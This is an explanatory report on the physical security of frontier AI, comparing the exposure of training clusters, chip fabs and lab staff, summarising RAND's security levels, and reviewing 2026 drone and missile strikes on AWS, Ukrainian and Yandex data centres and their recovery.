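# Physical security of frontier AI: are training clusters, chip fabs or lab staff most exposed to attack?

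## What has to be protected, and what does "more exposed" mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Producing it requires buildings full of specialised chips, factories that can make such chips, and people who know how to train a model on them. Physical security here means protecting those buildings, factories and people from theft, damage and injury. It overlaps with computer security, since a thief can copy the weights over a network or by entering a building, but it also covers losses that firewalls can't prevent. Attacks in 2026 on data centres and on people who work for AI companies made the subject more urgent.

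### Three assets and how they depend on one another

A chip fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. A training cluster consists of thousands of these chips, linked to work on one model at once, along with their power and cooling systems. The cluster sits in a data centre, a building or campus that may also run finished models for users or host ordinary cloud services. Lab staff are the executives, researchers, engineers and support workers of the companies that build frontier models. They decide what to train, write the code and keep the training run going. During the run, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume.

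Losses of fabs, clusters and staff take effect at different speeds. If a fab stops, the chips already in place keep working, and labs notice the shortage only when they can't fill their next cluster. A training run stops immediately if its cluster does, though a lab with a checkpoint stored elsewhere can resume on other machines if it has any. The effect of losing staff is harder to judge. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which collects figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. This might mean that a lab could spare its people more easily than before. But the average engineer there also contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, so each absence may interrupt more work, at least until a colleague takes over.

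The company that trains a model often owns neither the fab nor the cluster. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and Mint lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, AMD and Broadcom among the suppliers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, records Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The firm with the most to lose from an attack may therefore not be the one that hires the site's guards, though a lab with many suppliers can turn to others when one site fails.

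### The scale of each in 2026

The best public figures are for data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electrical power their computing hardware can draw. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle came first with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's range is therefore roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

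A big site can run many jobs in parallel or divide its machines among several users, so it is not the same as one big cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data centre when they share an owner or operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart. An attack that wrecks one building may leave the others running. But the amount at stake in one place is growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

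Far fewer companies make leading-edge chips. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States make the most advanced processors. TSMC makes most of the processors used in frontier clusters, mostly in Taiwan. AMD and Broadcom, which appear on Anthropic's list of suppliers, design processors and pay others to manufacture them, so a lab that buys from several chip companies may still depend on the same few factories. AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

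Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the numbers from the company's registration statement. OpenAI's headcount is less certain. An organisation chart in Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026) put it at roughly 4,500 in July, but Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026* gave the same figure as the starting point of a hiring plan, which Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026) had reported in March. Either OpenAI hired few people in those four months or the July figure was out of date.

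The two labs together employ roughly ten thousand people, including sales and support staff. Far fewer could lead the training of a frontier model, and the companies do not publish that number. Which number matters depends on the harm, since someone who wants to steal a training method needs one of the few people who know it, while someone angry at AI companies may attack any employee. A workforce that grows more than fivefold in 21 months also includes many recent hires whom their colleagues have had little time to get to know.

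### Four kinds of harm

When model weights are stolen, the lab still has its own copy, so it has nothing to repair, but it has no way to take the stolen copy back. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, added that a thief can also strip out the safety training that the lab gave the model before release. Know-how can be stolen too, and it can be worth as much as hardware. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. On that trend, a rival that steals a year's worth of methods gains about as much as if it had tripled its number of chips.

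Covert sabotage is interference meant to pass as a fault. A model performs worse than it should, or machines fail more often than usual, and engineers look for a bug. The loss therefore begins well before anyone starts to repair the damage. Thiergart thinks that even gradual sabotage could set a lab back substantially, because the lab keeps spending time and computing power on an underperforming model.

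Overt destruction is an open attack on property, such as arson or a drone strike. The attack is obvious, so the owner can begin repairs as soon as the site is safe. Little work may be lost if checkpoints survive elsewhere, but the loss of machines may be very large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which roughly indicates how long a complete replacement takes when chips, power and permits are available.

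Violence and coercion harm people, which matters more than the delay they cause a company. Violence can injure or kill, and it can frighten the victim's colleagues into leaving. Coercion, through threats or blackmail, wrongs the person under pressure and often leads to further harm, because an employee who gives in becomes an insider, someone with legitimate access who misuses it. A single operation can therefore begin with one kind of harm and lead to another. Thiergart points out that stolen secrets can also aid sabotage, because an attacker who knows how a lab works can plan it better.

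### Exposure and consequence

Exposure is how likely an asset is to be attacked and harmed, given who wants to harm it and how well its owner protects it. Vulnerability is only the chance that an attempted attack does harm. Consequence is the loss if the attack succeeds, including injury, death, lost work and recovery time, which is the time from the damage until the lost function is restored.

Security analysts often put such quantities into a simple product. Let *A* be the number of attempts to expect in a year, *V* the chance that an attempt does harm and *C* the average loss when it does. Then

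exposure = *A* × *V*

expected yearly loss = *A* × *V* × *C*

Suppose thieves take about fifty $2 chocolate bars a year from a corner shop, which replaces them with the next delivery. The shop also has a one in a thousand chance each year of being burned down by an arsonist, which would cost $300,000 and close it for many months. The chocolate is fifty thousand times as exposed as the building, but the expected loss from arson is three times as high, at $300 a year compared with $100 for theft. Exposure also differs from vulnerability. The shop's front window is vulnerable because any brick would break it, but it isn't exposed if the shop is on a quiet street where nobody throws bricks.

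The arithmetic is harder for AI. The shopkeeper can count missing chocolate bars, but nobody has a long enough record of attacks on fabs or training clusters to estimate *A* that way, so it has to come from a judgment about who would want to attack and why. *C* is hard to add up because a dead engineer, a stolen model and a month without a cluster have no common unit, and a single total would hide how someone chose to weigh them. It is safer to compare the three assets one kind of harm at a time, and to keep deaths and injuries in a separate column from money and delay.

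Recovery time also deserves its own column, because the harm a delay does to a lab depends on how far its rivals advance in the meantime. If a lab loses the world's largest site and needs fourteen months to rebuild it at the same size, the largest site elsewhere will by then have four times its capacity, provided the seven-month doubling that Epoch AI measured continues. Thiergart goes further and argues that if AI systems come to do most AI research, a lab sabotaged at the critical moment may never catch up. She says nobody knows whether such a lab would have days, weeks or months. Her argument requires research to accelerate very quickly and a single lab to win, but a reader who doubts either can still accept that a slow recovery does more harm when rivals are moving quickly.

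### RAND's security levels and classes of attacker

The most cited scale in this field comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers by their resources and skills into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It listed 38 routes an attacker could use to get at a model's weights, and rated how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker targeting an average technology company. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class, and assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also taken every measure in SL1 and SL2.

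| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's examples | Physical and personal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attempts | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Guarded data centres, visitor logs, office security |
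| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Frequent sweeps of the premises, tests of physical security, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the weights |
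| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such states put first | Supervised access for everyone, protection of executives and of staff who handle sensitive material |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available. The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, informally guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. That estimate is now a year and a half old. Work on SL5 has since produced a first set of requirements,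 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

RAND restricted its study to the "theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights" and set aside the protection of a model's integrity and availability, which sabotage and destruction damage. The 38 routes include armed break-ins and even a military takeover, but only because people who hold the building can copy the weights. A lab's SL rating therefore doesn't measure how well its data centre would survive a fire.

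Protecting weights from theft sometimes conflicts with protecting them from destruction. To make theft harder, RAND recommends that a lab keep its weights on a limited number of closely watched systems, and SL5 puts security well ahead of availability and rules out any backup method of recovering a lost encryption key. Protecting against destruction calls for copies in several distant places and a dependable way to decrypt them. A lab can manage this conflict by heavily guarding a few distant copies, but it can't resolve it by moving up a single scale of security levels.

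The ranking of attackers also fits violence and arson poorly. Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it, which makes sense for breaking into computer systems. But setting fire to a building takes much less skill than stealing a well-guarded model, and attacking an employee in the street may take none. The intelligence agency at the top of the scale may want a copy of the weights and have no interest in hurting anyone. Yet the benchmarks first include personal protection at SL5, for executives and people who handle sensitive material, so a lab could meet every requirement of SL4 and offer its staff no protection outside the office.

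Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, have since extended the framework to know-how, with 44 routes and a parallel set of five levels. Staff are much more central to this study, because methods are held in people's heads as well as in code and documents. The experts they consulted rated human routes to this knowledge as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. One of the main risks was an employee who says too much in casual conversation or at a conference. The measures at the upper levels include limits on researchers' travel and communication. But the study still covers only the leak of secrets, so it excludes an assault on a researcher who reveals nothing.

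## What has happened to data centres that were attacked?

Most of the public evidence comes from three military campaigns in 2026. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March, Russia began striking Ukrainian ones in September, and Ukraine hit three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in October. Most of these buildings ran cloud services, websites or internet networks, and only a small part of the damage affected AI. But a cloud data centre contains much the same equipment as a training cluster, so these cases give a rough idea of how much damage a strike does and how long recovery takes.

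### Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. A service that runs in two zones should keep working if one fails. At the start of 2026, AWS had one region in Bahrain and another in the United Arab Emirates.

In early March, Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain, which both host American military bases, in retaliation for a joint US-Israeli campaign. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) gives AWS's account of the damage. Drones hit two of its facilities in the UAE directly, and a strike near a facility in Bahrain damaged that one too. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to the equipment, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places. The outages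 affected some banking operations, according to a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Neither outlet reports injuries at the sites or rules them out.

In Bahrain, the March strike damaged one zone of the AWS region, and AWS began advising customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Most had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline. In the UAE, the strikes put two of the region's three zones out of action, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026), and AWS was still working on the region six months later.

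On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one particular zone of the UAE region. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers in both regions had already set up elsewhere, using backups or other means. The permanent loss therefore fell on customers who had neither moved in time nor kept a copy outside the region. AWS hasn't published how much data was lost, so nobody outside the company can say what share of the sites' data it was.

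AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 and one on the UAE "in the coming months", but gave no date for reopening either. The outages include both the time for repairs and the time spent waiting for the danger to pass. Public information doesn't let us separate the two, so the outages don't show how long it takes to repair a data centre. Iran was still a threat to the sites, and an owner has little reason to install new servers where another drone may hit them. Centrum.cz reports an Iranian claim to have destroyed the Bahrain facility with a missile on 21 July, which Amazon's account doesn't confirm.

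Centrum.cz reports that the Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's forces that claimed the attacks, said the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. It also reports that on 31 March Iran named eighteen American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as legitimate military targets. If that is right, a company that supplies computing to AI labs can become a target because of its nationality or its military customers, regardless of what runs in the data centre.

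### Russian strikes on Kyiv's data centres

A missile destroyed the Ukrainian government's reserve data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, and an attack in July 2026 damaged another important data centre in Ukraine, according to *«Скорбная Data»* (2026), a chronology by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. The strikes became systematic in September 2026, starting with BeMobile, a large commercial site where other companies rent space. Cloud providers there temporarily lost service and moved most of their services to reserve sites. A few days later, after reports that BeMobile had dealt with the damage, Russia announced that it had hit the site again.

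The effects on the public grew from 23 September, when a strike damaged network equipment and disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households in and near Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations at several Ukrainian media*. The next day Russia destroyed a data centre that housed the servers of MiroHost, a web-hosting company, which could not estimate when its services would return. Russia damaged or destroyed the data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies in the roughly two weeks after 23 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

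Preparation affected how well two companies withstood strikes in the same week. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike on 25 September damaged a data centre of Datagroup, a telecoms firm, which said that all its services continued from backup sites. Cosmonova, a provider whose customers include television channels, was hit on 25 and 26 September. It had to shut its data centre, and several channels went off the air. RBC-Ukraine's *Пошуки альтернативної "перемоги* (2026) reports that Cosmonova kept all its customers' data after the first strike because it had copies in other places. It had evidently protected the data better than the service, which needed working machines as well as copies of the files.

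Cosmonova said its employees were safe, but people died in the wider bombardment. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports at least three deaths and seven injuries, including a child's, in the 25 September attack on one district of Kyiv. It isn't clear whether any of the victims were in a data centre. Several of the Ukrainian sites were in city office buildings, where a strike endangers people who have nothing to do with the computers.

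Russia's Defence Ministry said the data centres provided internet services to Ukraine's armed forces (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). Ukrainian state bodies found no sign of damage to military communications. Each side had an interest in its version. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited by RBC-Ukraine, thinks Russia meant to weaken the economy and the digital services that civilians use, because its ground offensives had failed. The households' outage is consistent with that, but an attack aimed at the military would cause the same outage if the site also served civilians.

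Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange (a place where networks pass traffic to one another), thinks a total loss of internet access was never close. He told The Kyiv Independent that providers can limit the harm by duplicating equipment and spreading it over several places, including some outside Ukraine, but that this is expensive and many providers hadn't done enough of it. The destruction of one room could interrupt those providers' service for some time.

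### Three Yandex sites in four days

In the early hours of 8 October, a drone strike started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and the company shut down the whole site. Yandex said the fire damaged only infrastructure and injured nobody, according to 444's *Az ukránok megtámadták a Yandex egyik oroszországi adatközpontját* (2026). On 9 October, drones disabled several sections of its data centre in Kaluga. The company again reported no injuries, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. On 11 October, a third strike shut down the whole Vladimir site. Yandex's website lists five data centres, according to CNews' *Смещен с постов топ-менеджер, построивший дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026), so within four days it had lost two of them and part of a third.

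Sasovo alone supported an entire availability zone of Yandex Cloud, the company's service for business customers. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that the whole zone became unavailable and that Yandex advised customers to move to other zones and restricted the creation of new virtual machines. The railway company's website, a property portal and several news sites had trouble that day. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* relays an estimate that a source who knows Yandex's systems gave to The Bell, a Russian business publication. The source said Yandex could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but losing two would cause serious problems and damage to three could endanger its core services. This estimate fits what happened reasonably well.

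It is uncertain whether Ukraine meant to hit the Sasovo data centre, which stands on the grounds of a British-sanctioned factory that makes machine tools, some of them for Russia's defence industry. The Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the target was the factory, the data centre or both (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). President Volodymyr Zelensky said the same day that Russia was hitting Ukrainian data centres and that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion", but he didn't explicitly claim the strike. The hits on Kaluga and Vladimir within the next three days make an accident much less plausible for the campaign as a whole, but they don't settle what the drones were aimed at on the first night. The intended target matters less than it might seem to people who insure or guard a data centre, because a strike on a neighbouring building can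 also set the data centre on fire.

Attacks on other Russian companies followed. LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis, counts twelve large data centres belonging to Yandex, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company VK, and says that Ukraine struck six of them in October. Sberbank acknowledged damage to a site in the Saratov region, and users reported problems with several of its services, including its AI chatbot, GigaChat. LB.ua is not a neutral judge of how well the strikes worked, but the companies' own admissions cover most of its list.

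### How Yandex recovered

The recovery dates are unusually complete, though nearly all of them come from Yandex. Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026) reports that key cloud services were running again on 23 October, and that Yandex told its customers that the platform had returned to normal on 19 November. The company treated the 42 days from 8 October to 18 November as force majeure, during which its usual service guarantees didn't fully apply. It didn't charge cloud customers for October.

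These dates describe the recovery of the service, from which we can infer little about the state of the buildings. Part of the capacity came from zones that Yandex launched in October and November. Russia's digital minister said that the company had moved its key systems to reserve sites it had prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped to provide more, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). Six weeks is therefore how long a cloud service took to recover when it had other sites to use. Yandex has never published the extent of the damage, and in early December nobody outside the company could say how much of Sasovo or Vladimir was working. The best available figure for the hardware is a guess by experts whom Kommersant consulted in October, who expected that replacing the damaged equipment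 would take about six months.

On 10 November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of customer data in Yandex Cloud but could not recover the other 2.84%, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the lost data at perhaps 100,000 terabytes, drawing on the company's 2025 report. Yandex said customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. By 2 December, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), the company had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk, its consumer storage service, up from 99.55% in mid-November.

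The financial effect is harder to trace. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year on 29 October, and its shares had fallen by about 3% after the first strike. Such a small fall suggests that investors expected the company to cope, but it came before the strikes in Kaluga and Vladimir.

### The dispute over Yandex's supercomputers

The strikes on Yandex's data centres are the closest recorded case to an attack on a training cluster. Yandex used three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, to train its language models, including YandexGPT. Two were in Sasovo and one was in Vladimir, and the strikes stopped both sites. Accounts of what happened to the machines conflict.

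T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, concluded that all three were out of action. It first reported only that the strikes might have disabled them. A later version, summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), described an indefinite shutdown. Cleaning would take up to half a year, and replacing the Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russian companies to buy, would take years. It also reported that development of YandexGPT had halted.

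Yandex contradicted this on 26 October. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* reports that the company said none of the three machines was damaged, it had already moved them, and they would soon resume training language models. Yandex gave no restart date, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

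The two accounts partly agree. A machine that its owner has switched off, packed up and driven to another building is out of service even if every chip works, so T-invariant was right about the shutdown, at least for some weeks. They disagree about the state of the hardware, and neither side has produced evidence of it that an outsider could check. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it had shareholders to reassure. T-invariant had no such interest, but it based much of its case on what specialists thought a fire would do to such equipment. The public record doesn't confirm that the three machines were destroyed. One can safely say only that Yandex lost the use of its main training machines for at least 15 days and probably longer.

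Even if the company's account is entirely true, the episode suggests that training is harder to restore than consumer services. Yandex quickly restored its consumer services by moving them to other sites, but it had no spare supercomputer and had to wait for the old ones to arrive.

### Spare capacity and repeated strikes

| Case | What stopped | Spare capacity | Latest reported state | Permanent loss |
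|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | Two of three zones | Other AWS regions | Work continuing in September, no reopening date | Data that customers kept only in one particular zone |
| AWS, Bahrain | The whole region, from April | Other AWS regions | Offline in September, next update due in early 2027 | Data that customers kept only in Bahrain |
| Datagroup, Kyiv | Part or all of one data centre | Backup sites | Services ran throughout | None reported |
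| Cosmonova, Kyiv | One data centre | Remote copies of data | Data centre shut | No customer data in the first strike |
| Yandex | Two sites and part of a third | Two other large sites, reserve sites, new zones | Normal cloud service from 19 November | 2.84% of customer data in Yandex Cloud |

Amazon's Bahrain region was still offline after five months, while Yandex had its cloud back in six weeks, even though Amazon has far more data centres. One likely reason is that Amazon had less urgent need to rebuild. Its customers could move to regions in other countries outside the war zone, and most of them did. Yandex had lost too large a part of its own network to wait. The percentages also aren't comparable, since Yandex published the share of data it lost and Amazon did not.

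Warning time also helped Amazon's customers in Bahrain, who had some weeks between the damage to one zone and the loss of the next and used that time to move. Yandex's customers had one day before the strike on Kaluga and three before the strike on Vladimir. Anyone who followed the 8 October advice to shift work out of the Sasovo zone may have moved it to another site on the list.

Both companies had designed their networks for accidents. Suppose that each of two zones has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given month. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance of losing both in the same month is

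0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that the cause is an attacker who, having knocked out one zone, goes on to attack the second and succeeds half the time. The chance of losing both becomes

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in two thousand, which is five hundred times higher. The figures are invented, but the effect is real, and it explains how AWS could follow a sound design and still lose a region. A fire or a power cut doesn't look for the backup. Distance helps only when it puts the second site beyond the attacker's reach, or in a country that the attacker doesn't want to hit.

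Attacks do more harm when services are concentrated in a few large data centres. LB.ua says that the Ukrainian strikes did more harm than the Russian ones partly because Russia's digital services depend on fewer, larger centres. Zelensky has made the same point. Kyiv's providers were smaller and more numerous, so losing one interrupted fewer services. Frontier AI resembles the Russian pattern more than the Ukrainian one, because a few companies control a few very large sites.

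### Sabotage, arson and theft in peacetime

Outside war, the known cases are few, and most did far less damage. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia and had tried to get explosives from an undercover agent. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, he hoped to take down about 70% of the internet. No single building carries close to that share of traffic, but a bomb could still have killed the people inside.

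On Christmas Day 2020 a man set off a bomb outside an AT&T telephone exchange in Nashville, which was not strictly a data centre, killing himself and injuring several people. Phone and internet services failed across parts of several states, including some emergency-call lines, and AT&T restored nearly all of them within a few days. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone and found no wider political motive. Repairs took months at the Gulf sites, but AT&T's engineers could start as soon as the police let them in and faced no threat of another attack.

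Thieves who broke into data centres have usually wanted the equipment. In 2007 robbers attacked a night manager at C I Host, a hosting company in Chicago, and took at least twenty servers. The Register reported that it was at least the fourth such break-in there in about two years. A training cluster holds much more valuable machines, so the motive has, if anything, grown stronger. Companies have little reason to publicise a theft that no customer noticed, so the public record almost certainly misses many.

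An accident is a reasonable guide to the effect of arson. In March 2021 an apparently accidental fire destroyed one of the French cloud company OVHcloud's four data centres in Strasbourg and damaged a second. Nobody was hurt, but many customers without copies elsewhere lost their data permanently. The same pattern occurred on a larger scale in Bahrain and at Yandex Cloud.

A handful of cases from several countries over nearly twenty years is too few to estimate how often data centres are attacked, especially since many incidents go unreported. The cases suggest that peacetime attackers have so far been individuals or small groups, and that they have rarely destroyed a data centre. Most of the cases predate the political hostility towards AI companies, so they may not be a reliable basis for predicting attacks over the next few years.

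### From cloud sites to training clusters

No attack on public record has hit a leading American training cluster, so any conclusion about one has to be drawn from attacks on sites that differ in several ways, most obviously in size. Yandex designed the Kaluga site for 63 megawatts, about a sixteenth of the power that Epoch AI estimates for New Carlisle. The drones disabled several of Kaluga's modules but not all. A strike of the same force on a campus sixteen times as large would presumably destroy a smaller share of it, but the destroyed machines would cost far more in total than those hit at Kaluga if they were packed more densely or used newer chips.

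A cloud company can move its customers one at a time to whatever machines are free, but a training run needs a whole cluster at once, and clusters are slow to replace. The smooth recovery of Yandex's cloud is therefore weak evidence that a lab would recover as well. The weeks that Yandex's supercomputers spent out of service are better evidence. However, CNews reports that a source told Forbes they were three independent machines rather than one large cluster. Their chips are also several generations old, and a frontier lab would have more to move.

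The frequency of these attacks hardly carries over to American sites far from any front, which face nothing of the kind today. If LB.ua's count is right, Ukraine struck six of the twelve large data centres of Yandex, Sberbank and VK in a month, because Ukraine and Russia were at war and each had thousands of drones available. The strikes also can't be used to estimate how often an attempt succeeds, because news reports cover the data centres that burned, while a drone shot down twenty kilometres away is at most included among the dozens that an air-defence command counts each night.

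The low number of injuries may also be a poor guide to future attacks. Yandex reported none at Sasovo or Kaluga, and Cosmonova's staff escaped two strikes. Data centres employ few people for their size, which probably helped, but a growing frontier campus may have thousands of construction workers on site. An attack there during working hours could kill far more people than all the data centre strikes described here.

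Each of these attacks involved an explosion, a fire or a missing server, which made it obvious. Someone could steal model weights or covertly sabotage a data centre without leaving such signs. If either has happened at a frontier lab's data centre, the owner may not know, so the attack may be missing from any list of known attacks.

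## What makes a training cluster hard to defend and slow to replace?

Days after the strikes on Yandex, Connor Martin, a national security fellow at an American think tank, wrote that data centres are especially vulnerable because of their size, fixed locations and integrated systems (Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*). Training clusters have all three characteristics. But size and a fixed location also help the defender in some ways, while integration matters much more for a training run than for an ordinary cloud service.

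### Size, fixed location and integrated systems

Martin puts the historical average for a data centre at about 100,000 square feet, and frontier sites can be far larger. The Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which Iran has threatened, was originally planned to cover ten square miles, though the project is reportedly under review. A larger site has more roof to protect from air attack, but it is in some ways easier to defend against intruders on foot because it needs less fence for its area. If both sites were square, the ten-square-mile campus would cover about 2,800 times the area of the average data centre but need only about 53 times as much fence. Much of a campus is open ground, so the reduction in fence per chip is smaller, but open ground gives guards more time to notice someone coming.

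Owners of such expensive sites can afford good guards. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) lists fences, cameras, biometric checkpoints and robot dogs among operators' security measures. Martin told Scientific American, in an article Interfax-Ukraine carried in Ukrainian, that most of the industry's security standards focus on restricting physical access. A site can therefore meet the standards and have no protection against an attack from the air. That gap matters a great deal in Kyiv or Bahrain, but in Wisconsin the likelier problem is probably an intruder, which the standards do address.

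A data centre can't be moved out of danger the way aircraft can. Martin points out that the United States relocated bombers from Britain that same month. Chip fabs can't move either, so immobility doesn't make clusters more exposed than fabs. But the owner's initial choice of site does affect how exposed a cluster is. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates in The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. The largest American campuses are thousands of kilometres from any hostile army. A remote site also has fewer neighbours who could get hurt, although police and fire crews may take longer to reach it.

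Companies have limited choice over where to build a training cluster because it needs a great deal of electricity, cooling and fast network connections. Most companies also can't simply hide their sites. *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand* (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026) notes that government server farms are heavily protected and can go underground. But companies exploring underground sites face substantial technical and commercial barriers, according to Mint's *Decoded*, which summarises Martin's argument.

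Martin uses "integration" to mean that a data centre's systems depend on one another. Mint explains that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a facility even if every server is intact. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that data centres also rely on local power, water and data links outside the site. Some operators are building their own substations to reduce this reliance. Integration makes a stoppage more likely, but it can also make the damage cheaper to repair. If the chips survive, the owner has to replace only the supporting equipment, or can move the machines elsewhere, as Yandex says it did.

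### Why one failure can stop a whole run

The parts of a training run depend on one another more than the parts of the building that houses it. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across a group of chips, and they train many such groups on different text. In every step, each chip calculates how its part of the model should change. The groups then add their changes together and all apply the same update. No group can start the next step until the sum is complete. In the usual design, if one chip fails, all the others wait and then restart from the last checkpoint.

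Failures are routine at this scale. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Yet the chips spent over 90% of the time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 chips by the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Meta finished Llama 3 despite hundreds of disruptions, so Bloomberg Government's claim that "even the slightest disruption" can have long-term consequences for training is hard to accept.

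Larger clusters fail more often, with the average time between failures inversely proportional to the number of chips (*SPARe*, 2026). At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore be interrupted about every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate of less than half an hour between failures from network links alone, even if each link lasts five years on average. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, gives 18 minutes. Restarting a cluster of that size took them up to 10 minutes, leaving 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training.

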